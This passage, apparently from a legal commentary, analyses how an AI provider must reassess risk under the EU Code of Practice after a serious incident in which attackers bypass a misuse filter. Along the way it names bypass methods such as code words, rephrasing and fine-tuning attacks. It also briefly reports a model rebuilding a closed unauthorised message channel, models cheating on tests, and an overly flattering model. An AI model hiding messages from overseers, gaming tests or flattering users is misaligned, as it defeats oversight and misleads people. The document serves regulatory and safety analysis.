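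A provider that decides against a reassessment could record its reasons on a "defeater card", a standard format that Gohar and colleagues propose based on 46 publications. The card lists what triggered the doubt, which part of the system it affects, why the developers confirmed or dismissed it, what risk remains, and what would make them reconsider. The researchers have so far tested the format on only two case studies, but it would suit the decision in the running example. If the company concludes that one early event does not defeat its finding, it could use the card to record the starting parameters, explain why its scenarios already included the attackers' method, and commit to reopening the question if a second attack uses the same method.

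## Is it enough to add mitigations?

Adding mitigations is enough only if the incident has not materially undermined the provider's reasons for accepting the risk. If it has, the provider must do a full assessment and decide again whether the risk is acceptable. The provider may still fix the fault first and assess afterwards, and in an emergency it usually should.

### When the justification survives and when it fails

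Suppose attackers get a dangerous request past the filter in the running example. The company investigates and finds that the attackers used a known method and that the filter still stops 90% of dangerous requests, the rate stated in the Model Report. It blocks their accounts and trains the filter to recognise their wording. Measure 1.2 covers this response as part of continuous risk management, in which providers adjust their mitigations to what they learn. The company does not have to determine again whether the risk is acceptable, but under Measure 10.1 it must keep its detailed description of the model's safety mitigations up to date in case the AI Office asks for it.

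Now suppose the company finds that a new type of request has reduced the filter's success rate to 80%. This puts the estimate above the company's limit, so the justification fails and the company must do a full assessment. Mitigation is only part of the last step of that assessment, and after mitigating, the company must start again with risk identification. The process ends only when the company determines that the risks are acceptable or decides not to proceed.

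Signatories promise in Commitment 5, which Zacherl reproduces, to implement safety mitigations that ensure the risks are acceptable under Commitment 4. A provider therefore cannot know whether its mitigations are enough without applying its acceptance criteria again.

### What Measure 4.2 requires

The second paragraph of Measure 4.2, in the text of the Code that the European Commission published, applies when a provider does not determine the risks to be acceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon will not. The provider must take appropriate measures to ensure that the risks are acceptable, and will remain so, before it proceeds. In particular, it will:

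- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability (for instance by changing licences or usage rules), withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
- implement safety mitigations, security mitigations or both;
- conduct another round of risk identification, risk analysis and acceptance determination.

A provider may have to take these steps while its finding that the risk is acceptable still stands. For example, if a way around the filter is spreading through online forums, the filter may still stop enough dangerous requests to keep the risk estimate within the limit. But if the provider can foresee that the filter soon will not, it has to act now.

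#### Are the steps cumulative?

The three steps are most naturally read as cumulative. The drafters joined them with "and", whereas they often wrote "and/or" where they wanted to give providers a choice, including within the second step. "As necessary" qualifies only the first step. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) applies the same reading. Its hypothetical company restricts, withdraws or recalls a model as necessary, but always conducts another round of assessment before proceeding. The template is not official guidance, and METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

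However, a single change, such as limiting access to vetted users, could fulfil both steps, because it is a restriction under Measure 4.2 and an example of a safety mitigation in Measure 5.1. The steps are also conditions for proceeding, so another round of assessment would serve no purpose if a provider permanently stops offering, developing and using the model.

Article 55(1) of the Act obliges providers to assess systemic risks as well as mitigate them. A provider might object that the Code cannot make reassessment compulsory, since the European Commission describes it as guidance that creates no obligations beyond the Act. Even so, a signatory that skipped the new round would have to show in some other way that it had assessed the risk in light of the incident. Relying on this objection has also become riskier. During the first year, the AI Office undertook to treat signatories that had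 not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce full compliance with fines.

#### What the provider may decide for itself

The phrase "as necessary" lets the provider choose a restriction that fits the problem. If only anonymous users can exploit a weakness, the provider could require users to identify themselves instead of recalling the model. But the restriction has to serve the stated purpose of making the risks acceptable and keeping them acceptable, and the AI Office can examine whether it does.

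It is less clear whether a provider may decide that no restriction is necessary. The grammar permits this, and it would make sense if the provider could repair the filter within an hour. But the opening sentence of Measure 4.2 supports the opposite reading, because it makes acceptable risk a condition for keeping the model available. Even on the more lenient reading, the provider must take the other two steps. Otherwise, the paragraph would have little practical effect, contrary to the principle of *effet utile* that the European Commission used to interpret Commitment 8.

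A provider might also argue that restricting its model is unnecessary because attackers would switch to a competitor's. This resembles the reasoning behind "marginal-risk" clauses in safety frameworks, which cover situations where a provider may consider advancing its models' capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office emphasised that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards. The AI Office would probably be at least as sceptical of a provider that argued attackers would switch after an incident involving its own model.

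The word "appropriate" also leaves providers less freedom than it seems to. The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, so a mitigation is not appropriate merely because it is quick. Under Measure 5.1, it must also be sufficiently robust against people who try to defeat it, taking into account how the provider releases the model. A filter on the company's own servers may be appropriate for a model that customers can use only through those servers, but it would be almost useless if anyone could download the model's weights and run it without the filter.

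### When an incident is resolved

A repair alone does not resolve a serious incident, because the glossary's definition of a resolved incident also requires measures to assess the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" in that definition apply only to rectifying the harm, so a provider cannot skip the assessment just because it would be difficult.

If the company repairs its filter in March but does not assess the related risks, it will still have to send the AI Office updates every four weeks in the autumn. It has 60 days after resolving the incident to submit its final report.

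Resolving an incident does not always require a full assessment, because the definition covers only the systemic risks related to that incident. Read literally, it also requires only that the provider has adopted measures to assess those risks, even if the assessment is unfinished. The company in the example could resolve a cyber incident by testing the repaired filter and revising its estimate of cyber misuse, without reassessing the risk from biological weapons or the overall risk. If the incident has undermined the justification in the Model Report, the company must also do a full assessment.

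### The case for mitigation alone

Speed is a strong reason to act without a full assessment. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most risks, but a company can often update a filter in hours. If a published bypass completely defeated the filter in the example, every dangerous request would get through instead of one in ten. Expected misuse would rise tenfold, so four weeks of testing without a working filter would lead to as much expected misuse as 40 weeks of normal operation.

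Supporters of mitigation alone can also cite proportionality and the rule that providers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. Recital (f) encourages targeted methods that address a risk without unduly reducing a model's benefits. On this view, a provider that finds a local fault need only fix that fault, just as a car maker that finds a batch of faulty brake hoses replaces them without crash-testing the whole car again.

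The need to act quickly justifies adding mitigations before reassessing the risk, and the Code allows this. The continuous duty to mitigate in Measure 1.2 does not depend on completing a full assessment, and Measure 4.2 lists restrictions and mitigations before the new round of assessment. But urgency does not justify skipping the assessment once the emergency is over. Proportionality could justify skipping it only if the provider knows that the fault is local.

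### How does a provider know that a fault is local?

The provider has to do some assessment to find out whether the fault is local, so it would be circular to cite the fault's being local as a reason not to investigate. The car maker can replace only the hoses because it has established which batch was faulty, that the new hoses work and that no other part has the same defect. Similarly, the provider needs to know what caused the failure, whether the repair removes that cause, whether the repair has created a new weakness, and whether other claims in its Model Report depend on the same mistaken assumption.

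Suppose attackers got past the filter by writing in a language its developers had neglected. If the only problem was poor coverage of that language, more training data should fix it. But if the filter detects dangerous wording rather than dangerous aims, attackers can also defeat it with code words. After that training, retesting the filter in the neglected language would give good results in both cases. METR's list of known ways around filters and refusals includes rephrasing a harmful request and splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

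A narrow repair can fail. OpenAI closed a message channel, but this did not remove its model's tendency to use one, and the model rebuilt the channel.

A provider can decide whether it needs a full assessment without first carrying one out. Measure 1.2 provides for lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, that do not have to meet the detailed standards in Appendix 3. The provider can combine these with its logs and the root cause analysis already required in its final report on a serious incident. If they show that the fault is contained and the justification for accepting the risk still holds, the provider can add mitigations without a full assessment. If the cause remains unknown, the provider has no basis for calling the fault contained.

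### Testing the repair

A provider that understands the fault still has to check that its repair works. Under Appendix 3.3, the depth of testing depends on how much the acceptance determination relies on the mitigation. The appendix also requires tests under adversarial pressure, using at least state-of-the-art techniques. The Code's examples are jailbreaking, in which users word requests to get around a model's safeguards, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove them. A repaired filter may also soon become less effective if attackers are already studying it.

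Appendix 3.3 formally applies only to evaluations during a full assessment, so a provider that only adds mitigations under Measure 1.2 could argue that it does not have to follow the appendix. Measure 5.1 largely closes this gap because it requires mitigations to be sufficiently robust throughout the model's life, and a provider can hardly claim that a filter is robust if nobody has tried to break it.

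Repeating the original attack is a weak test, since the company designed the repair to stop it. A few new attempts are not enough either. Suppose testers make 50 new attempts to get dangerous requests past the repaired filter, and it stops 45, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The company needs a rate of at least 85% to stay within its limit, so the true rate could still be too low. If the filter stopped 450 of 500 attempts, the interval would run from about 87% to 92%. That would be reasonable evidence that the company is within its limit, but not that it has regained its full margin. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers, who may change their methods in response to the repair.

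Data from real use can partly make up for this. CADE reports that the AI Office presented ways for providers to complement earlier tests by analysing how people use a model after release. If the repaired filter blocks fewer requests of the original type but suspicious requests of another type become more common, attackers may have found a different route.

The AI Office may still find it hard to judge whether the added mitigations are enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they should be strengthened as models become more capable. GovAI's later report on biological risk recommends that providers report their evaluations of how well safeguards perform and withstand misuse. Without these results, the Office would have to rely largely on the provider's assurance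 that the mitigations work.

### Restoring a filter or covering a missed capability

Repairs that look similar can affect the justification very differently. In the example, the company might restore its filter from 80% to the 90% it had assumed. Or the incident might reveal that the model can find unknown flaws in industrial control software, an ability the original tests missed, and the company might extend the filter to block requests for such help.

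#### Restoring the filter

Restoring the filter makes a false premise true again. The capability test results still hold, the estimate returns to 0.1, and the company can defend its original finding with the same reasoning.

A reassessment is probably still due after the company repairs the filter, although it can be short. The company could argue that it no longer has anything to reassess, but its justification did fail while the filter stopped only 80% of dangerous requests. That failure is new evidence because it shows that the company overestimated its filter, which matters for the size of its safety margin. The company can reuse its capability results and will probably confirm its finding, perhaps with a wider margin. If the filter had still stopped 89% of dangerous requests, the justification would very probably have held, and the repair would have been enough.

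#### Covering a missed capability

Filtering a missed capability replaces the justification with a different one. The company accepted the model partly because it was of limited use to attackers. It would now be accepting a more dangerous model because the filter keeps people from using the dangerous ability. That calls for a new determination, in which the company has to consider several points that its original one did not cover:

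- *The filter may have to perform better.* If each request that gets through now leads to three times as much serious misuse, the estimate at 90% is 0.3 events a year. The filter would have to stop 95% of dangerous requests to bring it down to the limit, and almost 97% to return it to 0.1.
- *The filter may work less well on the new requests.* The 90% figure comes from tests with other types of request.
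- *The model may belong in a higher tier.* If it has reached the top tier, the company must apply the mitigations that its Framework prescribes for that tier. It also has to define a higher one, because Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.
- *A filter does not protect against theft.* Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filter. The company's choice of which attackers its security must withstand has to take into account what the model can do, so it may need stronger security as well.

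The company may well conclude that the risk is still acceptable. But it cannot base that conclusion on its original determination, which it made when it believed the model was less capable.

Some repairs fall between these two. If the company replaces its filter with identity checks, it might bring the estimate back to 0.1, but for reasons that do not appear in its Model Report. The company would need to assess the new safeguard and make a new determination, even if its capability results are still valid.

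### Could a safety fix have to wait for an assessment?

Measure 7.6 could delay some repairs. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an update of the Model Report, the provider must complete the update and the underlying full assessment before making the change available on the market. CSET accordingly describes the full process as necessary before a significant update to an existing model. The rule makes sense for new features, because a provider should check whether powerful new tools make a model dangerous before releasing them.

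Applying the rule literally to a safety fix could do harm. Suppose the company wants to retrain its model to refuse the requests that the attackers used. Further training can materially change a model's capabilities and tendencies, and the Code lists such a change as an example of a ground for an update. If every such example automatically required an update, the company would have to complete a full assessment before releasing the safer version, and attackers could use the flawed version in the meantime.

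A narrower reading avoids this problem in most cases. The rule applies only if the change itself triggers the update, and the general test for an update is whether something has materially undermined the justification. Making a model refuse more dangerous requests does not normally undermine it. If the incident had already undermined the justification, then the incident triggered the update, and the provider has a reasonable amount of time to complete it. This reading also serves the Code's purpose, because a rule against releasing unassessed dangers should not prolong a known danger. However, no official interpretation confirms this reading.

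| Fix | Must a full assessment come first? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts, restricting access or removing a tool | Very probably not | Measure 4.2 expressly provides for restrictions |
| Extending a filter | Probably not | The glossary treats a model with different mitigations as another version of the same model, but a stricter filter does not normally undermine the justification |
| Returning to an earlier version | Probably not, if its assessment still stands | The provider has already assessed that version, though it may share the weakness |
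| Retraining the model to refuse more requests | Depends on likely side effects | Retraining can also change other behaviour |
| Releasing a version with both the fix and materially greater capabilities | Yes | The added capabilities trigger the update |

Retraining is the hardest of these because its effects are difficult to confine. The Code requires providers to describe the limitations of their mitigations, and gives the example that training on undesirable behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. If a company retrained a model not to exchange unauthorised messages, the messages might stop, or they might become harder to recognise. A provider that has reason to expect such effects should not assume that its justification for accepting the risk will still hold after retraining.

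The rule has no exception for emergencies, but a provider can shorten the delay by reusing parts of its earlier assessment. The 20 business days are an example of adequate testing time, not a fixed minimum for every method. The option to send an interim report first also applies to updates, but it postpones only the full report, not the assessment. The company in the example could also extend the filter and restrict the affected function to vetted users on the same day, then release the retrained model after assessing it.

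## How is the decision remade, and may the model stay available meanwhile?

The provider remakes the decision by repeating the four steps it took before launch, this time with the findings of its incident investigation. The Code sets firm deadlines for reporting the incident but gives the provider "a reasonable amount of time" to update its Model Report. No measure automatically takes the model off the market in the meantime, but the provider has to act as soon as it can foresee that the new decision will be negative.

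### What can the provider reuse?

In the running example, suppose criminals get past the filter by disguising their requests with code words. With the model's help, they break into a logistics firm's network and copy its customer records. This is the condition the company listed in its Model Report, so it must do a full assessment.

Measure 1.2 allows the company to reuse parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It should check this for each piece of evidence, not just for each risk. The attack casts no doubt on the company's tests of what the model knows about biology. But if the same filter also blocks dangerous biology questions, the company has to revise its estimate of biological risk, because that estimate relied on the filter too.

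Some results may be out of date for reasons unrelated to the attack. If the company has given the model new tools since launch, the model's original hacking scores may understate what it can do now.

The company has to determine again whether each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable, using a safety margin that reflects how accurate its earlier assessments were.

Independent external evaluators normally have to take part in the new tests too. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of how to search for them, so a provider that starts looking only after an incident could lose a month. It can avoid this delay by keeping evaluators under contract. Some may already have access to the model, because Measure 3.5 generally requires providers to give external evaluators free access for monitoring after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

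### How does the incident investigation feed in?

Measure 9.2, which Zacherl reproduces, requires the provider to investigate the causes and effects of a serious incident "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". The provider must report the findings to the AI Office, and many of them correspond to a part of the new assessment:

- The chain of events shows whether the provider's risk scenarios included the attackers' route.
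- The harm and the people affected help the provider to check its estimate of severity.
- The root cause analysis covers the inputs the attackers used, the outputs they received and any safeguards that failed, so it shows the provider which tests to repeat.
- Related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, help it to estimate how often similar events will happen.

The company should save the failed version of its filter before repairing it. Otherwise, it may never find out how many dangerous requests that version let through, or whether other users had already discovered the code words. According to one recital, such information may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider becomes aware of an incident, so providers need to keep track of it beforehand.

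If the provider does not yet have some of the required information, it must record this in its incident reports. The safety margin has to cover the uncertainty from any gaps that remain when the provider makes the new decision. For example, if the company cannot tell whether the criminals used one bypass or several, it should not assume that closing one has solved the problem.

### What must the updated Model Report contain?

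The updated report has to cover everything the original covered, based on the results of the new assessment, so the provider cannot just attach a description of the incident to the old report. The update needs new versions of the justification, the details of the safety margin, the list of conditions under which the justification would fail, and the account of how the provider decided to proceed.

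The provider also has to supply evidence that the AI Office can examine for itself. Under Measure 7.3, this includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. If the company retests its filter, the Office can see some of the requests the testers tried. Commitment 7 allows the provider to refer to other reports it has given the Office, such as its incident reports, rather than repeat everything in them.

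The provider must describe in a changelog how and why the report has changed, and give a version number and date. A useful entry might explain that the provider had expected its filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests, that it stopped only 80% when attackers used code words, and that this raised the estimate from 0.1 to 0.2 serious events a year. It would then describe the repair and give the resulting estimate. An entry that said only "cyber risk section revised after an incident" would technically cover how and why, but it would be of little use. The AI Office already has the earlier version, so it can check whether the changelog leaves out an important change.

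The provider may also have to publish an updated summary, because Measure 10.2 requires providers to publish summaries, and updates to them, where necessary. The provider can leave out details that would help attackers, such as the code words.

### Who approves the new decision?

The Code does not name the person or body that must approve an updated Model Report. Under the glossary, an update is "confirmed" once it has the approvals required by the company's own governance procedures. Measure 8.1 does specify which responsibilities the company must assign.

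The European Commission's report on these rules concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification. It distinguishes between risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, risk assurance, and risk oversight. The table shows the arrangement under which a larger provider is presumed by the Code to have fulfilled the measure, and one way of applying that arrangement to a renewed decision.

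| Responsibility | Who holds it | Part in the renewed decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who also run activities such as research or product development | Manage the response to the incident and propose how to proceed |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | Lead the reassessment and challenge the proposal |
| Assurance | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate | Check that the process was adequate and report to the board |
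| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Question the others and, if the company's rules provide for it, approve the decision |

The executives who own the risk have a conflict of interest after an incident, so letting them approve the new decision alone would be unwise. They may have pushed for the original release, they manage the response, and they would lose revenue if the company withdrew the model. The Code assigns risk assessments to the executive responsible for support and monitoring, but it does not give that executive a veto. A company could grant that veto in its own rules, or send the decision to the board committee whenever the executives disagree.

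The person leading the reassessment also needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the provision of these resources. Computing power could easily become a problem, because the risk team may need a lot of it at short notice while the product teams want it for the next model.

The AI Office can compare the company's account of how it made the decision with the responsibilities described in the company's Framework. Outsiders can see much less. For biological risk, GovAI finds limited visibility into how providers escalate and respond to new findings, before and after release.

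### What are the deadlines?

After an incident, the provider has separate deadlines for reporting the incident and for updating its Model Report. The Code sets the incident deadlines in days and some others in "business days", so the incident deadlines presumably include weekends.

| What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Initial report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of its model's involvement |
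| Initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after learning of its model's involvement |
| Initial report on a death | 10 days after learning of its model's involvement |
| Initial report on serious harm to health, property or the environment, or on an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days after learning of its model's involvement |
| Intermediate reports | At least every four weeks after the initial report, until the provider has resolved the incident |
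| Final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Completing the Model Report update | Within a reasonable amount of time after becoming aware of the grounds for it |
| Giving the AI Office the updated Model Report | Within 5 business days of confirming it |

The provider cannot wait for proof before filing the initial report, because the deadlines also apply if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm. The deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances, which the Code does not define. The initial report does not need to include the root cause analysis. The Commission has published a reporting form whose fields follow Commitment 9 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

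After an incident, a provider may not be able to send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late. According to Measure 7.7, this option is meant to make it easier to place a model on the market, so it is doubtful whether it applies when the model is already on the market and the provider is not launching anything new.

#### How long is a reasonable time?

The Code does not define how long a reasonable time is. Its wording is that providers "should" complete updates within that time, which is slightly weaker than its usual "will". Even so, a provider can hardly take as long as it likes, because an update that never arrives would defeat the purpose of the rule.

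Other provisions give a rough idea of how long an update may reasonably take. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so an update that requires substantial new testing will normally take more than a month. The most capable models normally need an update every six months anyway, so the separate rule for incidents would add nothing if a provider could take that long to respond to one.

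How long a provider can reasonably take should also depend on how dangerous the model is in the meantime. With the filter stopping 80% of dangerous requests, the company expects about 0.025 serious events during a 46-day assessment. Without a working filter, it would expect about 0.13, which is more than it originally expected in a whole year. A provider that has restricted its model can therefore more easily justify taking longer.

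#### The company's calendar

The calendar below treats the attack on the logistics firm as a serious cybersecurity breach. Day 0 is a Monday, and there are no public holidays.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A security firm shows the company that its model was involved in the attack. |
| 4 | The company files its initial report, a day before the deadline. Quick tests suggest that the filter stops only 80% of requests that use code words, and the company restricts access to the model. |
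| 7 | The company has a repaired filter and starts testing it for the full assessment. |
| 32 | The 20 business days of testing end, and the first intermediate report is due. |
| 46 | The company determines that the risks are acceptable with the repaired filter, confirms the updated Model Report and treats the incident as resolved. |
| 53 | The AI Office must have the updated Model Report. |
| 74 | The AI Office must have the full report if the 15-day extension applies. |
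| 106 | The final incident report is due. |

The AI Office learns about the breach within five days but may wait more than seven weeks for the company's new reasons for accepting the risk. If the repaired filter fails its tests, the company has to improve it and test again, which could easily add another four weeks.

The final incident report may arrive almost eight weeks after the updated Model Report. The company should not hold back its root cause analysis until then, because its intermediate reports must include the required information as it becomes available. The company will also need much of that analysis for the new determination.

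The company must keep its incident documentation for at least five years. It must keep documentation such as its descriptions of the model's evaluations and safety mitigations for at least 10 years after placing the model on the market.

### May the model stay available in the meantime?

#### Arguments for keeping it available

The Code requires a provider to finish the assessment first only when a deliberate change to the model triggers the update. The drafters could have included the same rule for incidents in that paragraph, but they gave the provider a reasonable amount of time instead. This suggests that they expected many models to remain in use during the assessment.

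The six-monthly timetable supports this reading, because it requires the same full assessment and it would be absurd for providers to withdraw their most capable models twice a year during it. Starting a full assessment therefore cannot by itself end the provider's permission to offer the model.

The AI Act does not provide for automatic suspension after an incident either. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. This is relatively weak evidence about the Code, because the power also covers providers that never signed it. But it shows that the authorities have to take a separate step to get a model off the market.

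Keeping the model available also has a practical advantage, because providers would be much more reluctant to admit that they had grounds for a full assessment if every one meant suspending the product.

#### Arguments against

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may keep a model on the market only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The provider made that determination before launch, but it can no longer defend relying on it if it now has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons no longer hold.

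artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises the Code as requiring "immediate corrective actions" if risks are deemed unacceptable. The word "immediate" is not in Measure 4.2, but the measure does require the provider to make the risks acceptable *before* it proceeds. A provider that could leave an unsafe model on sale throughout a long assessment would also have little reason to hurry.

#### What can the provider already foresee?

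Separating doubt about the old justification from evidence that the new decision will be negative makes the two sets of arguments easier to reconcile. Doubt is enough to require a full assessment, but the old determination can reasonably stand while the provider investigates. Once a negative result is reasonably foreseeable, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to act without waiting for the assessment to end.

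The provider therefore needs a provisional answer within days. Suppose the company makes 50 quick attempts with code words on day 4, and the filter stops 44 of them, or 88%. The estimate would be about 0.12 serious events a year, below the limit of 0.15. The company must still do a full assessment because the listed condition has occurred, but it has a good argument for leaving the model available.

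If the filter stops only 40 of the 50, or 80%, the estimate is 0.2. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the filter's success rate is wide, from about 67% to 89%. The company needs at least 85% to stay within its limit, which falls inside that interval, so the old decision might still be right. But a negative decision is now reasonably foreseeable, and the company has to act.

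If a provider has no idea what caused the incident, it cannot make a useful estimate. The precautionary principle in the recitals then supports restricting the model until the provider knows more, particularly if the possible harm is severe.

This reading gives effect to both measures, but a court or the AI Office could take a stricter or more lenient view. Christoph Winter, general editor of the Cambridge Commentary, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI have more than one reasonable interpretation. He is referring to legislation, but the same is true of the Code.

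#### Temporary restrictions

A provider has options between leaving the model as it is and withdrawing it completely. In the example, the company needs to cut expected misuse by a quarter to get from 0.2 back to its limit of 0.15, and by half to restore its full margin. It might do this by limiting access to vetted users, removing a tool that attackers find useful or returning to an earlier version.

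The company has little time to test these restrictions, so it should prefer ones with predictable effects. Removing a tool is a reliable way to prevent people from using it through the company's service. Attackers might get around a new filter rule within hours, even if it looks less disruptive.

At least some companies can make such changes quickly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can roll back models worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It also said it had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that it had tested a worldwide rollback within 12 hours. These are the companies' own statements. Forrester's *Total Recall* reports a complete withdrawal by Anthropic, which suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive.

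Forrester warns customers that they may get little notice before a model is switched off. If a hospital relies on the model, a sudden withdrawal could cause harm. That risk is a good reason to consider partial restrictions, which might keep the model available to known customers with important uses, but it doesn't justify leaving a serious weakness open to everyone.

It is unclear whether even a restricted model may stay on the market while the provider completes the new assessment. Measure 4.2 lists restricting a model as an alternative to withdrawing it, which suggests some use can continue. However, a strict reading also requires the provider to finish the new round of assessment before it proceeds. The safest solution is to make a short interim determination for the restricted version, reusing earlier results where possible, and then complete the full assessment before lifting the restrictions.

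Lifting the restrictions early would be risky legally as well as technically. Restoring the model's access to a powerful tool could count as a deliberate change that triggers an update, and the company would then have to finish the assessment before restoring access. Removing a restriction may therefore take weeks, even though the company can impose one in hours.

#### What if the weights are public?

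If a provider has published a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. The provider cannot recall these copies, and most of the restrictions described above will not affect them.

It can still do several useful things:

- stop offering the download and ask other websites to remove their copies;
- restrict or withdraw any version that it hosts itself;
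- publish a safer version and encourage users to switch;
- give other companies tools to detect or prevent misuse, which Measure 5.1 lists as a safety mitigation;
- recommend measures that the authorities could take, which the provider must include in its initial incident report if it has any.

The provider can also change the licence, but criminals are unlikely to obey it. It can release a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one. These steps are most likely to help with accidents and with users who want to act responsibly.

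The Code's duties also become less suited to the problem once the weights are public. The duty in Commitment 6 to protect the model against theft ends on publication because the weights are no longer secret. The glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the provider retires the model from the market. A provider that withdraws the model could therefore argue that its monitoring duty has ended, although people are still using copies and the Code's purpose supports continued monitoring.

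A provider that reassesses a model after publishing its weights may find the risk unacceptable and have no way to make it acceptable. Before publishing the weights, it therefore needs a wider safety margin than it would need for a model it can switch off. Measure 5.1 suggests the more cautious approach of initially keeping the weights private.

### What else can the incident reopen?

#### The company-wide Framework

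An incident may show that the provider's general method is faulty. Measure 1.3 requires the provider to assess its Framework if the incident probably indicates that the risks from at least one of its models are unacceptable. In the example, an estimate above the company's limit would very likely meet this condition.

Another ground for a Framework assessment, which Measure 1.3 gives as an example, is that mitigations have become materially less effective. This may apply if attackers have learned a new way around the filter, even if the incident itself does not clearly show that the risk is unacceptable.

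The provider has to examine whether its Framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. Suppose the Framework requires monthly tests of the filter, but only with openly worded requests. If the provider ran every test, it followed the Framework, but the Framework was inadequate. If the Framework also required tests with disguised requests and the provider skipped them, it didn't follow the Framework. It would have to record why it skipped them and, if this could happen again, make a plan to prevent it.

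The adequacy assessment must also consider how the provider expects to develop and offer its models over the next 12 months. Testing with code words might be enough for today's model but not for a successor that can help attackers invent new disguises. After the assessment, the provider must update the Framework as appropriate and without undue delay.

If the company reassesses a model and revises its Framework at the same time, it could abuse the process by loosening its limit so that the model passes. Raising the limit from 0.15 to 0.25 events a year, for example, would make the estimate of 0.2 acceptable even though the model was no safer. The Code does not forbid loosening a limit, so the company would be more credible if it first applied the old limit to the model and then decided separately whether that limit was right.

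#### Models accepted by comparison

Suppose the company also sells a smaller model. It treated this model as "similarly safe or safer" for cyber offence, using the main model as the safe reference model, because the smaller model scored no higher on relevant tests and had the same safeguards. Among other advantages, this status exempts the company from independent external evaluations of that risk for the smaller model.

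Once the company's estimate for the main model rises to 0.2, that model can no longer serve as a reference for cyber offence. It loses this status only for the risks in question, so it could remain a reference for harmful manipulation if that comparison did not rely on the filter.

The provider then has six months under Appendix 2 to replace the reference model or complete the smaller model's assessment. Another company's model will rarely be a suitable replacement, because the provider would need access to everything required for a full assessment, including the weights.

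The repaired main model may be a better reference model for the smaller one. For these comparisons, the glossary treats each version of a model separately, so the version with the repaired filter could count as another reference model once the company has assessed it and the AI Office has received the updated Model Report. But if the smaller model still has the old filter, its safeguards are weaker than that version's, and the comparison will probably fail.

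The two models are similar models under the Code, so the incident can also give the company grounds to update the smaller model's own Model Report. The company has six months to complete the missing parts of the assessment, but if the code words also work on the smaller model, it needs to act as quickly as it would for the main one.

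## How have providers revised their decisions after the incidents of 2026?

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards and retested their models, and OpenAI halted some training until it had better evidence. Most of these steps concerned models in training or internal testing, and less is public about models that customers were already using. In its two main statements of August 2026, OpenAI did not mention a new decision on whether the risks from its released model GPT-5.6 Sol were acceptable.

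### OpenAI's rule for a released model

OpenAI says it will complete a systemic risk assessment and then update a model's Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the model's risks. This rule is in the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the Framework it maintains under the Code. OpenAI gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

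This is close to Measure 7.6. OpenAI writes that its test "could" be met in these cases, so it evidently does not think every serious incident requires a full assessment. Its wording fits both the case-by-case reading and the presumption. OpenAI leaves out near misses and incidents involving similar models, although as a signatory it must still consider them under the Code.

OpenAI also describes the six-monthly update more loosely than the Code does. In its exception for unchanged models, it mentions only material changes in capabilities and leaves out tendencies and affordances. The omission matters after an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI traced largely to its models' tendencies, such as cheating on tests and persisting with apparently impossible tasks.

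The framework does not name anyone who must decide whether an incident has undermined the justification. For deployment decisions, it refers to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older policy on severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee systemic risk.

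OpenAI's rule for new deployments is not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk unless further mitigations reduce the risk sufficiently. Measure 4.2 also requires providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market when necessary, but OpenAI has no public rule for this. The full Framework that the AI Office receives may be more specific.

The framework also covers less of a model's lifecycle than the Code's acceptance rule, which extends to development and internal use. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that result from a model circumventing oversight.

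METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares earlier versions of providers' policies, also finds capability thresholds in nine policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. These thresholds help a company choose safeguards as its models become more capable. A company needs a separate rule for incidents that reveal a bad tendency or a weak safeguard, because the thresholds are less useful when the model's measured ability may not have changed.

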